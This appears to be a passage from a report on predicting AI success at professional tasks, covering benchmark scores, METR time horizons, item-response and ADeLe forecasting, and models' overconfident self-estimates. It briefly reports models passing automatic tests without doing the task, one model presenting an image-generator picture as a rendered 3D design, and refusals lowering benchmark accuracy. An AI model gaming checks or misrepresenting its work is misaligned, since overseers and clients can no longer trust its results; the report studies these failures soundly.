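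On either reading of the table, an insurer should discount an expert's claim that its staff will work much faster with a tool already on the market. It should be equally wary of a claim that models won't be able to interpret a complex policy before 2030, and should set a date to test that claim again.

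## Tests built from real work and how far their scores carry over

Instead of relying on forecasts, an organization can look up how AI systems have scored on work like its own. An insurer that wants help deciding which risks to cover could look at SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, which tests underwriting decisions with incomplete and scattered evidence. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a web page that lists late-2026 scores on several tests of professional work, gives the best result as 30.5%, by Grok 4.7.

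The insurer could reasonably take 30.5% as the chance that Grok 4.7 would get one of the insurer's cases right if those cases were about as hard as the test's, and if the insurer gave the model the same tools and judged its answers by the same standard. Even then, the score would be only a base rate, and the insurer could not tell from it which cases the model would get right.

### Three tests of professional work

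OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including finance and insurance. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 well-specified tasks, each calling for work such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field compares the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as animating a one-minute advertisement or drawing a floor plan from a scan. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

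A third test, described in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting past projects that had taken days or weeks. Computer scripts grade nearly all the work, usually by comparing it with a reference answer that the AI can't see. The tasks include extracting figures from a company's annual report and calculating legal fees from a billing register.

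| Test | Grader | What counts as success | Best results, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | Work at least as good as an expert's | No current success rate; Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first among models |
| Remote Labor Index | Three reviewers | Work a client would accept as at least as good as a freelancer's | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.25%; GPT-6 Astra, 20.83% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Scripts | Full marks | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9%; Claude Opus 5.5, 43.4% |

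The Remote Labor Index figures, from Scale Labs, correspond to 51 projects for Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra, so a firm shouldn't use them to choose between the two models. The numbers are even smaller for a single industry. Agents' Last Exam v1.1 has 19 tasks in business and finance. If a model passed 9 of them, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

The GDPval ranking comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares models with each other, not with experts. It uses Elo ratings, which place wins and losses on a single scale, as in chess. Opus 5.5 is rated 1866, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anchors the scale, is rated 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, a grader would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. A firm can't tell from these ratings whether either model's work is good enough to use.

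Scores on these tests go out of date within months. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the test came out and 15.8% in mid-2026. Some of that rise came from better software around the models and larger budgets. The best result on Agents' Last Exam rose from 24.0% to 45.9% during 2026, but the newer version of the test uses a different selection of tasks, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

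### Why similar work gets such different scores

In OpenAI's published GDPval results, which predate the current models, the top model matched or beat the human expert roughly 74% of the time. At the time, no model had succeeded on more than 4.17% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, and Sun and colleagues estimate that the tasks in both take people hours to days, so the gap probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the standard of comparison or the length of the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly require office documents, while many Remote Labor Index projects require video, audio or 3D models.

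The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example of how models fail at the freelance projects. A client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

An insurer would have to decide whether its files are more like GDPval's tasks, which are well specified, or the underwriting test's, which deliberately leave the evidence incomplete. The best score on the underwriting test is 30.5%, so an insurer can't assume its results will be close to GDPval's just because it mostly handles documents.

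AI models can score very differently on two tests whose descriptions are almost the same. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long software engineering tasks in public open-source projects. The newer Opus 5.5 completed 16.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench CLI, which asks for changes to several files in open-source projects. A software firm that looked up only one of these scores would expect AI to complete either nearly all of its tasks or about one in six, depending on which score it found.

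Part of the explanation is that test designers choose how hard to make their tests. Sun and colleagues sorted their tasks into three tiers of difficulty. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier, 22.7% in the middle one and none of the 38 in the hardest. Its overall score of 24.0% therefore depends on how many tasks were in each tier, and nothing suggests that an ordinary firm's work has the same mix.

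Partial credit can also mislead a firm. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam v1.1 but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. The average includes credit for incomplete work, and someone would still have to find the faults in that work and finish it.

The software that runs the model also affects the result. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks with an agent program called OpenClaw and 7.2% with Codex. This is an extreme case. Among well-engineered setups, they found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of software. Still, a model's published score may not hold for a firm that runs the model in different software.

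Safety filters can cause a similar mismatch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answered any question that Fable 5 refused. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 93% with this substitution, but 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The average over all its tests barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, so only a firm working in one of the affected fields would have noticed.

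Finally, the grader may be wrong. Because human reviewers are expensive, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the reviewers on the average success rate of four older models, 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge passed far more projects than the reviewers did: 17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its success rates were no longer calibrated. A firm that uses AI to grade AI output can expect the same problem whenever it upgrades its models.

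### Predicting success from the length of a task

Instead of looking for a test that matches its work, an organization could try to predict success from how long each task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this strongly predicts whether a model will succeed on software and reasoning tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits the curve

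*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, and METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve gives an 80% chance.

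For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Together these imply that *β* is about 0.81. Suppose a firm wants a script that would take a freelance programmer an hour to write. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of getting it right. If the firm needs 95%, it should give GPT-5 only tasks that take a person less than about 4 minutes.

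The firm has to enter the time a skilled person who is new to the project would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it timed were like this, similar to a contractor or a recent hire. If the firm used the 15 minutes that its own programmer, who knows the system, might need to write the script, the curve would give 86% instead of 66%.

METR estimates much longer horizons for newer models, but with much less certainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's 80% horizon was only about an hour. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,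 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use these tasks to evaluate recent public models.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR has few attempts at some tasks and only estimates for others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's chance of writing the one-hour script could then be anywhere from 50% to 79%. The rate at which horizons grow, however, changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the time horizon is better for following progress than for deciding whether to hand over a particular task.

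The curve also has the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's formula gives GPT-5 a 96% chance of completing a 3-minute task and a 78% chance of completing a 30-minute one, but by Fithian's analysis the two should be about equally difficult for AI. Much office work falls in that range, so timing those tasks would not help a firm rank them by difficulty for AI.

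Outside software, a task's length may not predict success at all. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some art and programming projects that would take a person hours. However, success rates were low, and even the best model in this analysis, Fable 5, succeeded on only 38 projects, so the analysis could have missed a weak link between length and failure.

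METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work like this, an organization would need to know more about a task than its length. Researchers have built statistical models that combine many task features.

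### One success and repeated success

A workflow with several steps fails if any step goes wrong and nobody corrects it. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the workflow succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Ten steps at 99% each give about 90%, and ten at 95% each give about 60%. To reach 95% over ten steps, a system needs about 99.5% on each.

This arithmetic is a useful warning about long workflows, but real failures are less independent than it requires. If GPT-5 had the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of human work, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% success rate on 8-hour tasks. Its actual 80% horizon was shorter, at 25 minutes, but METR's curve gives it a higher chance of completing an 8-hour task, at 26%.

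This pattern makes sense if the model can do some tasks and not others, whatever their length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The simulated business tasks described earlier showed a similar split.

Newer models can be more consistent than their average scores suggest. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks, and it succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%). If every run had the same chance of success, we would expect the model to pass about 16 tasks all three times. It passed 20 tasks at least once, so three of its five failures were on the one remaining task. The other two failures were on one or two tasks, which means it passed 18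 or 19 tasks all three times.

Whether another attempt will help depends on why the system failed. METR's original article suggested that agents struggle more to string actions together than to do any one step. However, when Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7, they found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute these failures mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. An agent that doesn't know how an engineer would approach a job will probably fail again on the next run.

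### Small changes in what the user writes

A system can also succeed on one version of a request and fail on another. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 541 requests whose responses a script can check, such as one for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. They made ten variants of each by rewording the request, adding a harmless extra instruction, or changing a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead. A model received credit only if it got all ten right.

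GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, on the sets of ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell by 61.8%.

Requiring ten successes would lower the score of any model that isn't perfect. If GPT-5 had failed each variant independently 4.1% of the time, it would have completed 66% of the sets. Wording also doesn't explain the whole drop, because "around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400". The study still shows that accuracy on one version is a poor guide to accuracy on all of them. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on the original requests and 7th on the sets of ten, so a firm that chose its model by the usual score could have passed over a more dependable one.

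An insurer could reduce this risk by using fixed forms and instructions for its own staff. It can't control how customers write, so it should expect a claims assistant to be less consistent than a tool that reads the same form every time.

### Whether AI is dependable when answers can be checked

Many people predict that AI will be dependable on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This rule has a plausible basis in how companies train models. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares office work to training robots in simulation. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor stays still, but hammering a nail is much harder to simulate, since small errors in the forces between hand and hammer can teach the robot a technique that fails in reality. Programs and formal proofs follow exact rules, so a model can practice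 on them millions of times and apply what it learns to real tasks. Lee argues that most professions depend on other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well.

METR's judgment tasks fit this account. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the agent reliability study discussed earlier, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models are weak on open-ended tasks.

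But AI fails many checkable tasks. Scripts can grade Agents' Last Exam, and the best model still fails more than half of it. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands, but only 23.3% on the 105 Agents' Last Exam tasks that an agent can attempt the same way. Both tests check results automatically, so checkability can't explain the difference. SWE-bench CLI is another counterexample, even though it tests programming, where checkability should best predict success.

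There are also exceptions where AI succeeds at work that a script could not mark. The first freelance projects that AI completed mostly involved making sound effects, logos and advertisements, separating vocals from music, writing reports, and retrieving data. Apart from data retrieval, few of these have an answer that can be checked automatically.

Lee's argument is narrower than the popular rule and fits these counterexamples better. It concerns whether an AI company can recreate a task in training, which requires more than being able to grade it. Sun and colleagues suspect that models have been trained far more on tasks close to programming than on specialized professional work, which would explain low scores on checkable tasks. But AI companies seldom publish what they trained a model to do, so a firm can't easily apply Lee's version of the rule.

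Checking can still make an unreliable system worth using. In the earlier coverage-check example, staff cost $5 a claim and a wrong answer that reached the customer cost the insurer $95. An unchecked system that was right only 30% of the time would lose $65 a claim. If a free automatic check caught every error and sent those claims to staff, the same system would save $1.50 a claim, before the cost of running the system.

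Few firms have an automatic check for the work they want to automate. Programmers can often test new code by running it, though METR has people review suspicious runs because models sometimes pass an automatic test without doing the task. The scoring scripts in Agents' Last Exam usually work because an expert has already done the job and supplied the answer. An insurer has such answers for old claims and can use them to test a system, but it doesn't have them for new claims.

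## Statistical models that predict success from a task's features

Two insurance claims that each take a handler 20 minutes can differ in how much law they involve, how many documents someone has to read and how clearly the customer wrote. Any of these features might affect an AI system's success more than the time the task takes a person. Researchers have tried to predict success from many such features at once, starting from a method that test designers developed for students.

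### Ability minus difficulty

A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy one. Item response theory separates the student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = σ(*a* − *d*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Here *a* is the student's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. To apply this to AI, researchers treat systems as students and tasks as questions. They find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which systems succeeded on which tasks. A system with an ability of 1.2 has a 77% chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1.2, and a 14% chance on one of difficulty 3. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but uses the logarithm of the time a task takes a human in place of difficulty.

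*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of 11 current agents on 250 computer security tasks. In each task, the agent has to find and repair a security flaw that the researchers planted in a real software project, without breaking anything else. It gets no hint of what the flaw is or where it is. On the task of median difficulty, the Rasch model predicts a 77% chance of success for the top four agents (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7, and 42% for the other five.

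The formula also gives expected success rates for other tasks. If a task is hard enough that the top group succeeds 50% of the time, the middle group should succeed about 32% of the time and the bottom group 18%. Success on the median task can overstate success across the whole set. The top four agents succeeded in only about 66% of their attempts overall, because some tasks were far harder than the median, including 20 that no agent ever solved.

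The Rasch model assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent, which is only roughly true. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar estimated abilities, but in four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this difference is luck, but the best agent also varied by type of security flaw.

The percentages describe the same attempts that the researchers used to fit the model, so they are not forecasts. An insurer can't look up the difficulty of its coverage check, because a task has no difficulty score until several systems have attempted it. To make a forecast, someone has to estimate the difficulty from the task itself.

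### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026) describes ADeLe, a method that replaces the single difficulty rating with 18. Each rating runs from 0 to 5 or more and measures one source of difficulty, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or the volume of material. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved without her seeing might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

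The researchers wrote a scoring guide for each demand and had GPT-4o apply all the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions to build an ability profile for each. For each demand, they plotted how a model's success rate fell as the rating rose, leaving out questions rated higher on any other demand. The model's ability is the rating at which it would succeed half the time. One small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in the benchmark GSM8K is rated only 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, and the model got 90.5% of that benchmark right. It got 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where some demands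 reach 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a buyer could not have predicted the difference from their names.

The forecasts come from a random forest, a statistical method that averages many simple decision trees. The researchers trained one for each language model on each question's ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. They added a 19th rating for how hard the answer is to guess. To use the method, an insurer would have a language model rate its coverage checks with the same guides, then enter the ratings into a forest trained on its own system's results. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop, but the insurer would first need those results on thousands of benchmark questions.

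### How well the ratings predict

The researchers tested the forests on questions they had held back from training, and compared them with two predictors that used each question's wording instead of its ratings. One was another random forest, given a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a version of the language model LLaMA trained to predict success. The table gives average AUCs across the 15 models, with the average gap between predicted and actual success rates in brackets.

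| Held-back questions | ADeLe ratings | Summary of the words | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

A forecast that gives every question the model's average score has an AUC of 0.5. On familiar tasks, the trained LLaMA ranked questions as well as the ratings did. On new benchmarks it ranked them much less well, probably because it had learned features of the wording that did not apply there. The ratings also stayed much better calibrated. An organization's own work will rarely resemble a public benchmark, so the bottom row is closest to its situation.

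The averages hide a difference between models. On new benchmarks, the ratings predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUC of 0.83, only slightly below the 0.88 on familiar tasks. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The o1 result matters today because most current models, like o1, reason at length before answering. The researchers think predictions get worse on unfamiliar questions mainly because the training data covered too few combinations of demands. The data also included too few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. The best models in late 2026 would fail even fewer of these questions, so predicting their failures would require harder ones.

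Part of the predictive power also comes from features that may not vary across an organization's tasks. For example, multiple-choice questions are easier to guess than open ones, so a rating for guessability helps predict success across 20 benchmarks. The same rating would not help an insurer predict which coverage checks an AI will get right if every check ends in a yes or no.

### The figure of 88%

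*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft's research arm, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The figure appears to be an AUC, which is not the percentage of questions the forecast gets right. In the tables of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, these two models have AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones.

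Even a true accuracy of 88% would be hard to interpret without the base rate. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 84%, so predicting success every time would have been just as accurate as those rates.

Much of the AUC could come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o scored 27% on a chemistry benchmark and 99% on one about date arithmetic. If all 20 benchmarks had the same number of questions, a forecaster who gave every question its benchmark's average score would reach an AUC of about 0.81 without distinguishing between questions from the same benchmark. The benchmarks differ in size, so the real figure would differ somewhat, but most of the improvement over chance, from 0.5 to 0.88, may require no knowledge of individual questions. The results on new benchmarks are more impressive because the forest had no average scores for them and had to predict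 from the ratings which were hard.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

Most of ADeLe's questions need only an answer, but an agent fixing software has to explore files, run commands and respond to the results. This may make it harder to judge a task's difficulty from the wording of the request. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict success on four coding benchmarks. They returned to a single difficulty score per task, but estimated it from the task's features. Claude Opus 4.6 rated most of these features, such as how complex the repair is and how easy it is to verify.

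They also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions:

*P* = σ(*a*ₘ + *a*ₛ − *d*).

This lets them estimate how a model will perform in a scaffold it hasn't been tested with, provided they have separate results for the model and the scaffold.

| What was new | Benchmark | AUC of simple baseline | AUC of prediction | AUC with difficulty from actual results |
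|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

In the almost perfect results for new agents, each "new" agent was a new pairing of a model and a scaffold that the researchers already had results for, and other agents had attempted the same tasks. The method can't make predictions about a newly released model that has no results yet. The baseline in these rows is the share of other agents that solved each task, and it does well by itself. A firm that has recorded how earlier systems did on its own tasks may therefore already have a useful guide to which tasks will be hard for the next system.

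Predictions for new tasks beat the baseline on all four benchmarks, but they used information a manager would seldom have, such as the correct solution and the tests that check it. When Ge and colleagues used only ratings of the written request, the AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and hardly changed on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On GSO, a benchmark about making programs run faster, it fell from 0.774 to 0.710, no better than the baseline of 0.718. How well the written request predicts difficulty seems to depend on the kind of work.

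The researchers also compared forecasting an agent's ability with testing it. Their forecast for a new pairing that had not yet attempted any SWE-bench Verified tasks was about as accurate as an estimate based on its results on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting with the forecast no longer improved the estimate.

### A high AUC with no knowledge of the tasks

The simple baseline for new tasks uses each agent's average success rate as its predicted chance of success on every task. It scores an AUC of 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified, where chance is 0.5, even though it has no information about which tasks are hard. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) explain why in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks.

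Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. The strong one succeeds on 90 and the weak one on 30. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tasks gives the strong agent a 90% chance on every task and the weak agent 30%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The strong agent accounts for 90 of the 120 successes, and the weak agent for 70 of the 80 failures. In 66% of pairs, the success is the strong agent's and the failure is the weak agent's, so the success has the higher forecast. In another 31%, both attempts are by the same agent, so the forecasts tie. The AUC is therefore 0.81.

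A firm that has bought only the strong agent would get the same 90% forecast for every task. The AUC for that agent alone is 0.5, so the forecasts would not help the firm choose which tasks to hand over.

Krsteski and Meyer show that this happens in real data. They fitted abilities and difficulties to the results, then replaced the difficulties with worse ones and measured how much the AUC fell.

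| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Share of pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, from actual results | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Another task's, at random | 0.610 | 50% |

The middle rows have 0% because they don't rank any task above another. They still have higher AUCs than the bottom row. Even random difficulties, which are wrong for nearly every task, give an AUC above 0.5 because the agents' abilities are still right.

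An AUC of 0.8 in a study of many agents could therefore come entirely from knowing which agents are good and which benchmarks are easy. That might help someone choose a system. But an insurer that already has a system and is choosing between its coverage check and its fraud check needs a forecast that distinguishes between tasks, and a forecast that doesn't could have the same AUC. ADeLe is less open to this objection because its researchers built and scored a separate forest for each model, though its AUC can still come partly from differences between benchmarks.

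### Ranking the tasks themselves

To remove both problems, Krsteski and Meyer compared each task only with others in its benchmark and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For their predictor, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task from a description. Five small open models then measured how predictable that text was, word by word, because a hard task may produce text that is harder to predict. The predictor combined these measurements with other features, such as the structure of the description and a numerical summary of the reasoning.

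The rank correlation was 0.399 when the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks excluded from its training. Squaring these figures suggests that the forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in rank on familiar benchmarks and 5% on unseen ones. The length of the description alone gave correlations of 0.086 and 0.101, so the more elaborate predictor was more accurate than length alone.

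In a second analysis with slightly different methods, the researchers counted how often their predictors put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order. The predictors were right about 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks, and the best method was right 60% of the time on unseen ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy also varied widely between unseen benchmarks, so an insurer could not count on even 60% for its own tasks.

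These figures may understate how accurate such predictors are. The "actual" difficulties are themselves estimates, based on an average of only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, and no forecast can predict their random errors. On the other hand, these estimates measure how hard a task is for agents in general, including some from 2023. A firm wants to know how hard the task is for one current system, and the general estimate may be a poor guide to that.

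Forecasts also save less when the alternative is a single attempt at the task. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running a task ten times uses 25 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that AI providers charge for) as a forecast, so a single attempt uses only 2.5 times as many. A firm that can let the system try a task safely and tell whether the result is right may do better to try it, though arranging the trial and checking the result could cost far more than the tokens.

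Predicted difficulty can also help a firm interpret a failure. If a system does much worse on a task than predicted, the task itself may be faulty. Krsteski and Meyer describe a coding task that was predicted to be of about average difficulty but that agents solved only 9% of the time. OpenAI had found that the task's instructions left out necessary information. This is only one case, but a firm could check its own instructions before concluding that the AI can't do the job.

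### How much is just the type of task

If these models' predictions rest mostly on broad differences between tasks, a firm might do nearly as well with a short list of success rates by task type. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *SearchHorizonBench*. They had an agent running on a DeepSeek model answer 1,632 questions that require combining facts from several sources. The questions were of five types, such as comparing two things or linking a chain of two, three or four facts.

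Predicting the average success rate from earlier data for every question produced a Brier score of 0.2145. The main forecast, which corrected a language model's predictions using 120 earlier questions, improved this to 0.1797. Predicting the average for each question's type achieved 88.9% of that improvement, with a score of 0.1836. The difference between these two forecasts is small enough to be due to chance.

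The main forecast did help within some types. For questions linking two facts, it scored 0.2239, better than the 0.2457 for the type's average. But on comparison questions, which the agent got right more than 95% of the time, it scored 0.0579, worse than the average's 0.0387. When a system almost always succeeds, a forecaster who tries to pick out the rare failures can easily do worse than one who always predicts success. This is a drawback for an organization that requires high reliability before deploying AI, because it will mostly use AI on such tasks.

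A list of success rates by task type requires results for each type and treats every task within a type as equally risky. An insurer could use such a list to learn that its system handles food-spoilage claims better than injury claims, but not to decide which injury claims to withhold from the system. The study also covers only short factual questions, and task type may matter less when the types of work are more alike.

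Ning and colleagues mainly studied a different decision, whether the agent should search the web again before answering. On a separate set of 400 questions, allowing further searches raised success from 69% to 74% but used more than six times as many tokens. The benefit varied greatly between questions, so with a good forecast the agent could have searched again only where it would help and avoided much of the extra token use. None of the forecasts based on earlier data explained even 2% of that variation.

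An insurer faces a similar choice if it can send some claims to a slower, more expensive system. Knowing which claims are hard is not enough, because both systems will fail on some of them. More data did not solve the problem in the search study either. With 1,100 training questions from the same agent and search engine, the study's best predictor explained an estimated 0.7% of the variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

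## AI systems' forecasts of their own success

An insurer that lacks the data for a statistical model could ask the AI system how likely it is to check a given claim correctly. The insurer can get this answer before the work begins, at almost no cost.

Early research gave some reason to trust these forecasts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. Models trained on trivia could partly tell which arithmetic and programming questions they would get right, but their probabilities for these questions were poorly calibrated. The models may also have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than which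 ones they could answer themselves. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability, each predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's.

### Why success over many steps is harder to predict

When a model forecasts whether it can answer a factual question, it already has all the information it will get. An agent forecasting whether it can repair a program has to do so before it reads the files or runs the tests, and its later steps may correct early mistakes or introduce new ones.

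*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models' confidence predicted their success on research questions that can take dozens of web searches. Five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, stated their confidence at every step. The average AUC for distinguishing successes from failures was only about 0.60 halfway through, where 0.5 is chance, but rose to 0.85 by the end. The models often switched from one line of search to another, on average 8.5 times per question on one benchmark, and their confidence in a line they later dropped was largely unrelated to the final answer. They were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of their answers were right.

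Confidence was more informative halfway through jobs done with typed commands, where three of the models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.78. The researchers suggest that agents change course less often on such jobs because each command can alter files and limit what the agent can do next.

### Estimates before, during and after 100 software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to forecast success at several stages of each task. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and for each, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success.

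Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the project but not run or change anything. During the work, it could see what the other agent had done so far. Afterward, it could see the finished change but still could not run the tests. In a final version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating. The table shows the average estimates, with AUCs in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
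|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Three-quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

All the estimates made before or after the work were far too high. Their Brier scores were all worse than 0.25, so always answering 50% would have scored better.

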